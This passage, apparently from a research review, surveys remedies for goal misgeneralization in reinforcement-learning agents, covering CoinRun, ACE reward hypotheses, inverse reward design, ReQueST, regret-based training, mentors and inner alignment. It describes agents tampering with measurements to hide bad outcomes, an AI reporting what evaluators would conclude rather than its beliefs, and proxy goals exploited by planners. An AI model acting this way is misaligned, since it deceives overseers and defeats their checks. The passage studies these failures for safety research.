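Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE is sensitive to the bound. On the standard Waterbirds pictures, which are not fully ambiguous, ACE reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9 percent with a bound of 0.5, but only 53.9 percent with a bound of 0.1, with a reported spread of 12.8 points either way. DivDis scored 67.7 percent with a spread of 8.1 points, so ACE's advantage at its better setting is not clear-cut. ACE did separate the two features better, as the head meant to learn the background was right 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.9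 percent for DivDis.

The researchers suggest finding the bound by trying many values and watching the loss on validation data. As long as the bound is below the true mix rate, the heads can find enough real disagreements, and the loss should stay about the same. Once the bound is too high, the heads have to disagree on examples where the features agree, and the loss should rise. This rise was a very strong signal on artificial image sets and a moderately strong one on more realistic sets. But the method takes many trials, and the researchers chose their cut-off for a rise in the loss knowing the true mix rate and the test results, which a designer would not know.

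Like Pagliardini and colleagues, they warn that heads can disagree because of an unrelated feature. In CoinRun, this could produce one hypothesis about the wall and another about monsters, and a person choosing between them would have no good option.

One test in the paper, measurement tampering detection, looks more like an AI safety problem. A model learns to predict measurements meant to show whether an outcome is good. In the trusted training examples, the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" have the same labels, much as the coin and the wall have the same reward. In the untrusted examples, an agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones.

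Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on two collections of such cases, using language models with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters and averaging results over eight random seeds. An existing method that looks for traces of tampering did best, with AUC scores of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first collection and fell short on the second, but beat DivDis on both. The ranking understates ACE's result, because ACE didn't use the measurements from the untrusted examples. If a skilled agent left no traces, the best method might stop working while ACE still had a signal to use.

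However, ACE had some help. The researchers set its bound at 0.1, close to the actual share of fake successes among the untrusted examples, which was about 10 percent. They also used the fact that tampering makes bad outcomes look good, never the reverse, so ACE only had to look for disagreement in one direction. In a real case, a designer might reasonably know the direction but would rarely know how often an agent tampers.

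The main experiments in the 2025 paper don't use reinforcement learning, and the paper cites the original goal misgeneralization work but not the CoinRun result. Armstrong and Maranhão worked on both papers, so the CoinRun agent may have used an early form of the published method. But that agent also needed a way to explore, a reward model that works with very few rewarded frames, and a retraining procedure. The 2025 paper's main experiments don't test any of these.

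Aligned AI has since worked on other things as well, including AI Chaperones, a system introduced in August 2025 to detect and prevent one-sided emotional attachments to chatbots. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public code for the CoinRun agent, no independent replication, and no test of ACE in another reinforcement-learning environment. CoinRun itself is public, so another team could build the published loss into a reward model and try the test again. A success would support the general approach, but a failure would be weak evidence about the 2023 agent, because the team would have had to guess at the rest of its design.

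## What should an agent do when its reward hypotheses disagree?

An agent with several reward hypotheses can check, before it acts, whether they all rank the same plan highest. If they do, it can go ahead. If not, it can ask a person, look for a plan that does well under all of them, or stop. These last three responses depend on the agent detecting the relevant disagreements.

### Disagreement as an alarm

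The crudest alarm compares the rewards that the hypotheses assign to each state, but it goes off too often because reward functions can differ without affecting behaviour. In the earlier example with cells A, B and C, the two functions gave different rewards for the same steps but ranked every route in the same order. A better alarm measures how much reward the best plan under one hypothesis would lose under another, compared with that other hypothesis's own best plan. For those two functions, the loss is zero. For the coin and the wall, it is zero in the original levels and can be the entire reward in the altered ones.

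Diversification also causes false alarms, because it trains heads to differ. D-BAT pushes its second network to disagree with the first on every unlabelled example, so an agent that stopped at each disagreement would rarely act.

The hypotheses can also agree when they are all wrong. If every head has learned to reward the wall, they will agree about a coin in the middle of the level, and the agent will run past it without any warning. Agreement is good evidence that the hypotheses are right only if they could easily have differed, and heads trained on the same data tend to share mistakes.

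An agent can have some protection even when all its reward hypotheses are wrong. The method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalizes actions that change its ability to pursue them, compared with doing nothing. This tended to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward even when that reward was not in the set. Krasheninnikov and colleagues object that such a penalty discourages any plan with a large impact. They would prefer an agent that starts such a plan and stops just before an action that would close off its options.

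### Right, coin or both

Suppose an agent in an altered CoinRun level assigns equal probability to the wall and coin hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. The agent is certain to reach either goal if it tries for that one alone. If it tries for both, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise dies before reaching either.

| Plan | Wall hypothesis | Coin hypothesis | Average | Worst case | Sum of logarithms |
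|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only go right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −∞ |
| Only get the coin | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −∞ |
| Do both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.446 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

All three rules favour doing both, but they disagree when that gets riskier. If doing both works only 40 percent of the time, the average favours a single goal, by 0.5 to 0.4, while the worst-case rule and the sum of logarithms still favour trying for both. Those two rules can disagree about a plan that scores much higher under one hypothesis than the other. For example, a route that scores 1 under the wall hypothesis and 0.3 under the coin hypothesis has a worst case of 0.3, so the worst-case rule favours doing both, which scores 0.4. The sum of logarithms favours the route, by −1.20 to −1.83.

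Prudent ACE maximizes the average reward across its hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that this is the same as planning with a single reward function, the mean of the hypotheses. Here the mean gives half a point for the wall and half for the coin. The agent collects both because it usually can, and its uncertainty makes it no more cautious than that.

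*When Goodharting is optimal* describes a similar choice for a robot that can move left or right. One hypothesis rewards it for each turn spent in the left square, and the other for each turn in the right square. If the robot has 100 turns and gives the left hypothesis a probability of 0.6, it maximizes its average reward by spending all 100 turns on the left, for an expected 60 points. If each reward were instead the logarithm of the turns spent in that square, the best plan would be 60 turns on the left and 40 on the right. The sum of logarithms is therefore an average with steeply diminishing returns, and whether a designer should use it depends on whether people's values have such returns. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* says diminishing returns are especially hard to predict, and adds that competition for resources may make the rewards conflict.

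The scale of the rewards matters too. In the version of the game that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin gave a reward of 10. If the coin hypothesis kept that scale while the wall hypothesis gave a reward of 1, the average would be 5 for getting only the coin and 4.4 for doing both at the original odds, so the agent would ignore the wall. Multiplying a reward by 10 doesn't change which policy maximizes it, so the training data give no reason to prefer either scale. The sum of logarithms avoids this problem because multiplying one hypothesis's rewards by 10 adds the same constant to every plan's total. But the logarithm is undefined for negative scores, and a plan that scores zero under any hypothesis is ruled out however well it scores under the others.

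### The wall has to come first

Whether an agent can do both depends on the rules of the game. In the original CoinRun, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, taking the coin ends the level, so the agent has to pass the coin and touch the right-hand wall before coming back for the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues do not mention changing this rule for the altered levels. If they kept it, the prudent agent had a longer and more dangerous trip than an agent that wanted only the coin, which may partly explain why it took the coin less often than the agent that received a human choice. They report only how often each agent took the coin, so their results don't show how often the prudent agent achieved both goals.

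The order also affects what a cautious agent should do while it waits for an answer. The agent can walk to the wall and still take the coin afterward, but not the reverse. The kind of agent Krasheninnikov and colleagues want could therefore head right immediately and ask its question before touching the coin. Waiting would reduce the reward only slightly. With the discount of 0.999 per step that Langosco and colleagues used, a reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps 90 percent of its value.

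### Adding a reversed hypothesis

The average no longer ranks any action above another if we add a third, equally likely hypothesis that penalizes the agent by 1 for reaching the wall and by 1 for taking the coin. This hypothesis is the negative of the sum of the other two. Going right scores 1, 0 and −1 under the three hypotheses, getting the coin scores 0, 1 and −1, and doing both scores 0.8, 0.8 and −1.6. Each of these averages 0, the same as standing still.

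Under the worst-case rule, the agent stands still because every other plan risks a negative score, while the sum of logarithms is undefined. Armstrong's reply to Filan's blockchain example applies here too, but it assumes that such hypotheses are off the list or very improbable.

Reward hypotheses that are partly opposite can be worse than ones that are completely opposite, because the agent still acts. In *All I know is Goodhart*, an agent knows one part of its goal, and the unknown part is as likely to be good as bad. Averaging cancels the unknown part, so the agent pursues only the part it knows. If a CoinRun agent were sure that the wall was good and had no idea whether coins were good or bad, averaging would send it straight to the wall. It would behave like an agent that had never considered the coin, even though it represented its doubt correctly.

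Asking a person helps in both cases. With two hypotheses, an agent that knows the answer can score 1 instead of 0.8, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 0.2. With the reversed hypothesis added, knowing the answer raises the expected score from 0 to 0.67, because the agent would stand still only when the reversed hypothesis was true.

### The designed reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. They use the term "inverse reward design" for inferring the true reward from that evidence. In their example, Alice designs a robot and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. Alice's reward is flawed, unlike CoinRun's, but both leave the agent unsure what its training reward implies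 in a new environment.

The method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. If r̃ is the written reward and r* the true one, then

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp( β × the expected true reward of a robot that follows r̃ in training ).

A larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. No training route touches lava, so every possible value for lava stays as likely as it was before the calculation.

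Disagreement among reward hypotheses helps only if the planning rule uses it. Suppose a cell of lava is worth −1, 0 or +1 under three equally likely hypotheses, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A direct route takes 10 steps and crosses two cells of lava, while a detour takes 14 steps and avoids lava. The direct route averages −1.0 and the detour −1.4, so a robot that maximizes average reward drives through the lava. A robot that maximizes worst-case reward takes the detour, because the direct route could score −3.0 and the detour always scores −1.4.

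Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case over a sample of possible rewards. They found that choosing the worst hypothesis separately at each step was much more robust than choosing one for the entire route. With a small sample, one hypothesis may penalize lava and another some other terrain, without any hypothesis penalizing both.

They also show that a worst-case rule needs a reference point. In the CoinRun table, both hypotheses give standing still a score of 0. Suppose the designer instead measures every plan against going right, by subtracting 1 from each score under the wall hypothesis. Going right then scores 0 under both hypotheses, while doing both scores −0.2 under the wall hypothesis and 0.8 under the coin hypothesis. The agent now goes right and ignores the coin instead of doing both, even though subtracting a constant doesn't change either goal. Giving the robot's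 starting state a value of zero makes it stay put when it is very unsure. In their trials, giving zero to the average behaviour in training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity of the training and test maps.

The inverse reward design experiments used a grid world. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of the cells in the test maps were lava. In one version, two sensors identified the terrain equally well during training, but in testing some cells looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that literally followed the written reward went to these cells. The robot that used inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed. This is the same idea as going to both the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

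The method avoided such problems reliably when the robot could read the terrain type directly. It did about as well with only 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava indicator. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as the target.

The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method fails if no hypothesis comes close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to fixing flawed rewards.

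### Inventing the situations to ask about

Armstrong suggested that an agent's world model could supply situations in which two features separate. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had already built something close to this, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. ReQueST learns a model of the environment from random exploration and uses it to generate hypothetical behaviour. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four networks learn from the labels, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied.

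ReQueST constructs four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour on which the four networks disagree most
- behaviour that they expect to be very good
- behaviour that they expect to be very bad
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

The second kind can catch mistakes that all the networks share. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map. The early demonstrations ran up and to the right, and the networks learned that continuing past the goal in that direction was also good. ReQueST showed the user places past the goal because they had high predicted rewards, and the user labelled them neutral. Looking only for disagreement would have missed the mistake if all four networks had made it, which is quite possible because they learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds.

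In that experiment, the agent started near the goal during training and near a trap during testing. Two comparison methods, which asked only about behaviour in the training environment, never learned about the trap. Their agents ended up in it 75 percent of the time and never completed the task. ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. But the researchers had written the rules of movement into the model and let ReQueST ask about any position on the map, so the experiment shows what good questions can achieve when the agent's model can already generate the dangerous states. The researchers acknowledge that learning such a good model from exploration is hard in complex visual environments.

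ReQueST also did much better than the alternatives at recognizing the handwritten digits 0 to 4 after starting from the digits 5 to 9, although its image generator had seen all ten. When the training and test situations matched in the digit and map tasks, it did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes worse. In a car-racing game, it beat the alternatives even though the situations matched, because it deliberately looked for rare events such as driving off the road. Leaving out questions about the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most in that game, while questions based on disagreement mattered more for the digits and the map.

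In all these experiments, programs that knew the true reward simulated the user. Real people would find some constructed scenes hard to judge and might be unable to evaluate very long tasks.

### Settling the ambiguity with instructions

A person's instructions may already show which hypothesis is right. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses demonstrations and short instructions to teach a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug. (IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.) If a person guides the arm in a curve around a laptop, the demonstration fits a preference for avoiding the laptop, but also one for staying close to the human or for curved paths. The instruction "Stay away" doesn't identify what to avoid on its own, but it can when combined with the demonstration.

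GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. It explains how the demonstration departs from the shortest path and rewrites the instruction, for example as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter. Training penalizes the reward model if random noise in an unmarked number changes its output. This soft penalty worked better than deleting the unmarked numbers, since a wrong deletion permanently removes information.

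With clear instructions, a model that simply received the instruction as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well as the method. On a real robot arm, the gap between the trajectories the method chose and the best available was 44.8 percent smaller than the simpler model's, and 59.4 percent smaller when the researchers supplied the correct marks.

Hwang and colleagues tested vague instructions on six simple preferences, each involving one object. The language model's rewritten instructions included the right one 76.4 percent of the time. Rewriting raised the F1 score of the marks, which combines how many marks were right with how many of the relevant numbers they covered, from 0.670 to 0.783, compared with 0.882 for clear instructions. On preferences it had not trained on, the full method picked the better of two trajectories 21.4 percent more often than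 the simpler model trained on the vague instructions. That comparison somewhat favors the full method, because they trained on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting.

The language model could return several readings when more than one was possible, but it returned only 1.12 on average. In almost a quarter of cases none of its readings was right, so a robot that asked for help only when they disagreed would often have pursued a wrong goal.

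## What do other remedies for goal misgeneralization achieve, and what do they need?

When ordinary training leaves an agent's goal ambiguous, instructions and questions about imagined behaviour give it more information about that goal. A designer could also put that information into the training levels, or give the agent a mentor when it starts work. Each remedy needs something different, and a designer may be able to supply only some of these things.

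### Expected value and regret

The most direct remedy is to vary the training levels. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels made a large difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a small share may not be enough in other environments, and what training could aim for instead.

Their explanation rests on regret, the reward a policy misses compared with the best possible policy for the same level. If V(π; θ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in level θ under the intended goal, then

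regret(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximizes expected value, the average of V over a fixed mix of training levels. Minimax expected regret instead looks for the policy whose average regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it. It helps to imagine an adversary who studies the policy and then picks the mix.

Suppose the coin is away from the wall in 1 percent of CoinRun's training levels, and collecting it earns a reward of 1. One agent always runs to the wall and, for simplicity, never touches a coin on the way. Another goes for the coin but dies in 5 percent of levels, wherever the coin is.

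| Agent | Average reward in training | Regret, coin at the wall | Regret, coin elsewhere | Average reward later, coin elsewhere in 90% of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the wall | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Seeks the coin, sometimes dies | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A perfect coin-seeker would average 1, only 0.01 more than the wall runner, so training on expected value could end with either agent if it stops within 0.02 of the best average. The adversary would choose only levels with the coin away from the wall, where the wall runner's regret is 1. An agent would have to take the coin in at least 98 percent of each kind of level to bring its worst-case regret down to 0.02.

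In practice, the training incentive to seek the coin is even weaker than this, because agents that run to the wall pick up coins by accident. The standard agent in the ACE experiment took the coin in 59.13 percent of altered levels. If a perfect agent could take every coin, this agent would lose only 0.004 of the average reward in training, but its regret on the altered levels would be 0.41.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculate how much a policy that always pursues the proxy can lose after deployment. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy objective does badly on the intended one. If the proxy-pursuing policy loses more than C on each distinguishing level, and these make up a share β of the levels it meets after deployment, it loses more than βC on average.

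Minimax regret rules this out because the mix of levels after deployment is one that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there cannot exceed its worst-case regret. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within a small margin ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε after deployment. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels has worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

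This guarantee does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training, because the adversary may choose any level the designer can construct. But the reward must also be correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and add that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything about its level. If some levels hide the coin behind one of two identical doors and end when the agent opens the wrong one, every policy has an average regret of at least 0.5 on those levels. The worst-case measure then gives the agent no reason to reduce a regret of 0.4 on other levels. The researchers suggest that a refined rule, which then compares policies on the remaining levels, could fix this.

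### How regret-based training picks its levels

Nobody can search every level for the worst mix, so practical methods, called regret-based environment design, approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of these methods. Both keep a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret.

In about two-thirds of its cycles, robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws new levels from the training mix, runs the agent on them without training, and stores the levels with the highest estimated regret. In the other cycles, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates.

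ACCEL does the same but also edits levels. After each training cycle, it makes 12 small random changes to each level just used, such as adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point, and stores the edited levels on which the agent's regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could create many distinguishing levels from an existing one, but none from an ordinary level.

Both methods need to know how well the best policy would do in a level. In practice, they take the highest reward any version of the agent has earned there and subtract the current version's average reward. For comparison, the researchers also used a graph algorithm that solves each maze exactly, which is possible only because the mazes are simple.

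When the researchers tried an adversary that simply looked for levels with low reward, the resulting agents did badly everywhere. Walls cut off the goal in about 80 percent of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with about 18 percent of freshly generated ordinary mazes. A regret-based adversary discards such unsolvable mazes because even the best policy earns nothing in them, so their regret is zero.

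### Results in three mazes

The experiments used mazes of 13 by 13 squares in which a mouse earns rewards:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the proxy is to go to the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, so the proxy is to go to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key to open each chest, and only chests give reward. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

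The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, then tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. With a fixed random mix, agents misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until the share reached about 10 percent. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The 2 percent that helped in CoinRun therefore does not generalize to all environments.

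Regret-based training worked with a smaller share of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of it worked at 1 percent, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001 percent. At 256 new levels per cycle, a run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million levels, so at the lowest share only about 16 of them would have been distinguishing. ACCEL found these levels and generated more of them.

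Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent trained on a fixed mix with 0.1 percent distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, agents trained for 1,500 million steps were still less robust than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million. However, regret-based training is slower per step because it also requires playing levels that the agent does not train on. A run took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

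The dish experiment also tested how the ease of learning a feature affects misgeneralization. The agent's input normally marked the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the dish was marked only once, even training on a fixed mix was somewhat robust at low shares. Marking it more often made that training much more prone to misgeneralize but changed little for the regret-based methods. This is an advantage of those methods, since a designer often can't tell which feature a network will learn easily.

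The methods still fall short of the theory. Even some fairly robust agents ignored cheese in particular squares. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than a fixed mix of training levels. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely earns a high reward by chance, so the best recorded reward was too low and the estimate was small where regret was large. This is worrying because, outside simple mazes, a designer would have only the practical estimate.

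Finally, the methods failed when training contained no distinguishing levels, except for a version of ACCEL whose edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese to a random square. To write such an edit, a designer has to allow the cheese's position to change. The designer could randomize every feature of a level to avoid guessing which one matters, but only in a simulator that represents all the features and gives the correct reward when they change.

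### Asking a mentor

An agent that never trained on distinguishing levels could still ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and a mentor agent with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the rewards at equal rates of asking.

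The simplest triggers used the agent's own uncertainty. For example, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold taken from training. With any of five such triggers, the agent earned more reward than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the triggers did not differ significantly.

But the agent was sure of its actions while it was making its mistake. It hardly ever asked when it came across a coin in mid-level, and mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin.

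Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a network trained to recognize ordinary observations and flag unfamiliar ones. It clearly beat the uncertainty triggers when applied to the agent's internal features, but only slightly when applied to the raw image. An agent that asked the mentor for help at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the uncertainty triggers. The researchers suspect that random asking works because it brings in the mentor before the agent has gone past the coin.

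Two controllers were trained directly on the altered levels to choose between the agent's action and the mentor's, to find out how much better an agent could do. Both beat every other method, and even the mentor playing alone. The controller that received the raw image called the mentor on 11.4 percent of steps when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that received only the agent's internal features called the mentor on 6.1 percent of steps with a coin in view and 13.4 percent without one, because it had learned to do so near ledges, where coins often lay.

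Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. This fits the finding that the critic's output in an earlier CoinRun agent did not depend on whether a coin was visible, but the evidence is indirect. The controller may have relied on ledges because they were a good enough guide, without learning to use a coin signal even if the features contained one. Training a small network to predict the coin's position from the features would test the claim directly. If the claim is right, reward heads built on such an agent's features could not represent hypotheses that disagree about the coin.

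The mentor in this experiment had learned from rewards in the altered levels, so it had the knowledge the first agent lacked. A person could act as the mentor, but would have to do much more than give the single answer ACE needs. An agent that asks for help on 10 percent of its steps needs ten interventions in a level of 100 steps, and the agents here learned nothing from the help, so they would need it again in the next level.

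Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the approach to 19 environments, including games and robot tasks, and let agents hand control back after asking. They compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask. None was best in more than 3 environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well.

Danesh and colleagues use practice runs in the training levels to tune how readily an agent asks for help. The trained agent acts as the expert, and a poorly trained one acts as the learner. This can teach an agent to ask when it lacks skill. But an agent that has learned to run to the wall instead of the coin doesn't lack skill, and its goal coincides with the right one in the training levels, so the practice runs could not expose its error. The altered CoinRun levels they test on differ in difficulty, not in where the coin lies, so the results don't show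 how well the approach handles a wrong goal.

### When no training level separates the goals

More varied levels don't help if none of them separates the intended goal from the alternatives, and regret-based training helps only if its edits can create levels that do. A mentor can still help if the agent asks in time. Training several reward hypotheses or asking questions about constructed behaviour can also help, if unrewarded levels or the agent's own model provide a situation that separates the goals and a person can judge it.

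A designer can also inspect the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which a person can read as a series of simple tests. In one grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general goal, and the agent got stuck in new levels where either was moved. Reading the tree required no distinguishing levels, but it only detects the problem, and it is unclear how well this approach would work for policies too large to read. Brown and Young (2026) predict which goals a training history will produce, which could warn a designer but doesn't correct the goal.

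Some goals differ only where the people giving feedback can't see the difference. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. If its developers have no measurement of sunshine, they can't reward true answers about sunshine directly. An AI that reports what its evaluators would conclude earns the same reward as one that reports what it believes, as long as the evaluators are right. The paper proves that training based only on feedback about behaviour can't guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

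This is consistent with the minimax regret result, which assumes a correct reward in every distinguishing level. Here the evaluators get the distinguishing cases wrong, so the correct reward is missing. Asking a person to choose between two hypotheses fails for the same reason, unless the person can later learn the truth another way, such as from a better instrument.

| Method | Extra information needed | Test environments | Best result | Main failure | Can it work if no training level separates the goals? |
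|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training levels | Rewarded distinguishing levels | CoinRun, three mazes | 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun | Needed about 10% in two mazes | No |
| Minimax regret | A few such levels and a good estimate of regret | Three mazes | ACCEL with exact regret worked at 0.001% | ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than a fixed mix in Keys and Chests | Only if edits can create distinguishing levels with correct rewards |
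| Mentor | Someone who knows the right action, on call | CoinRun | More reward than without help, even with rare requests | Asked too late; random asking did as well or better | Yes |
| Several reward hypotheses (ACE) | 50 unrewarded levels and one answer | CoinRun | Coin in 71.70% of levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent | Still missed over a quarter of the coins | Yes, if the unrewarded levels separate them |
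| Questions about constructed behaviour (ReQueST) | A model of the environment and a person's labels | Digits, a flat map, a racing game | Never entered the trap on the map | Needs a model that can generate the dangerous states | Yes, if the model can generate such situations |
| Readable policy | A person to read it | One grid world | Showed the flaw before testing | Detects the wrong goal but doesn't correct it | Yes, for detection only |

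## Does choosing the right reward give the agent the right goal?

When a person picks the coin hypothesis over the wall hypothesis, the designer learns which reward to train on. But training on the right reward does not guarantee that the agent's policy will pursue the right goal. The original CoinRun agent was rewarded for taking the coin throughout training and still learned to run to the right.

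### The reward and the learned goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines outer alignment as the match between the designer's purpose and the reward, and inner alignment as the match between the reward and the goal the trained system pursues. Choosing among reward hypotheses improves only outer alignment. The paper applies the term inner alignment only to networks that themselves search through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly on some objective. The CoinRun agent may not do this, but its behaviour still departed from its reward.

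Two networks with different goals that act identically in the training levels earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can press a button, which always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A reward model could learn the correct reward function from the data, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press. But an agent whose goal is to press the button and an agent whose goal is light will both press as often as they can, so the same data don't determine the agent's goal.

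They also give a reason why training may favour a proxy. An agent that pursues the reward itself has to work out in every new situation which actions lead to it. Pursuing a proxy that reliably leads to the reward saves this work. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to want dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but it may later vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

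The same thing can happen when a policy retrains on the chosen reward hypothesis. Suppose the coin is the only yellow object in the altered CoinRun levels. A policy that takes the coin and one that touches anything yellow then earn the same reward there, even if the chosen hypothesis is exactly right. They behave differently only in later levels that contain other yellow objects, such as yellow monsters. The designer could collect states from those levels and start again, but each round removes only the ambiguities that its own levels expose.

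The designer can at least use the chosen head to check the policy, by running the policy in new levels and seeing whether the head gives it a high score, without asking anyone. If the head learned to reward coins, a policy that ran into yellow monsters would score badly. The check fails if the head also learned to reward yellow, which is quite possible because it learned from similar frames.

Hubinger and colleagues consider replacing the trained policy with a hand-written planning algorithm that uses a model to predict the reward. Training then improves the predictions directly, even where a bad prediction would have led to good behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues also note that training still doesn't fully determine what the reward model predicts in new situations. Training several reward hypotheses addresses this weakness, so it arguably works better with a planner than with a trained policy.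 But a planner also seeks out states that the reward model overrates, as the policies did in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues.

People disagree about whether ordinary training produces agents that pursue reward for its own sake. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The essay argues that model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment, will not generally produce such agents. The question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern for the opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

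### Old goals survive new training

Brown and Young used a policy-gradient method to measure how changing the reward affects a learned goal. Their agents saw randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes as images. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, and an episode ended at the goal or after 200 steps. The goal was one of 12 objects, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring).

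Twelve agents trained for 3 million steps, each on a different object. Eight copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. Brown and Young tested them by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, if either, over 100 episodes. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

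These agents' preferences outside training were fairly coherent, even though they had never had to choose between two objects. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze.

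The agents often learned to prefer only part of the goal. An agent trained on a red cross later strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Of all the features, agents preferred crosses most and black, the colour of the maze walls, least.

Agents also kept goals from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. This was true across the two-stage agents, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

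When the goals did share a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature in the second stage. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. With some pairs of goals, the average reward did not dip at the change because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal, so a designer watching the reward would have seen no sign of a problem.

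### Predicting a goal from its training history

Brown and Young explain these results with a small model of training that they call latent policy gradients. It tracks ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value v is the sum of contributions from its colour and its shape, and the probability that the agent reaches the object when it is the only one in the maze is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Simulated training raises the goal's value to a fixed target and then stops. Other constants set how fast the agent learns each feature, and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 constants to the data for all agents.

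A simplified version, worked out here by hand, shows why old goals persist. It assumes that all features are equally easy to learn, start at zero and do not affect each other, and that training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.

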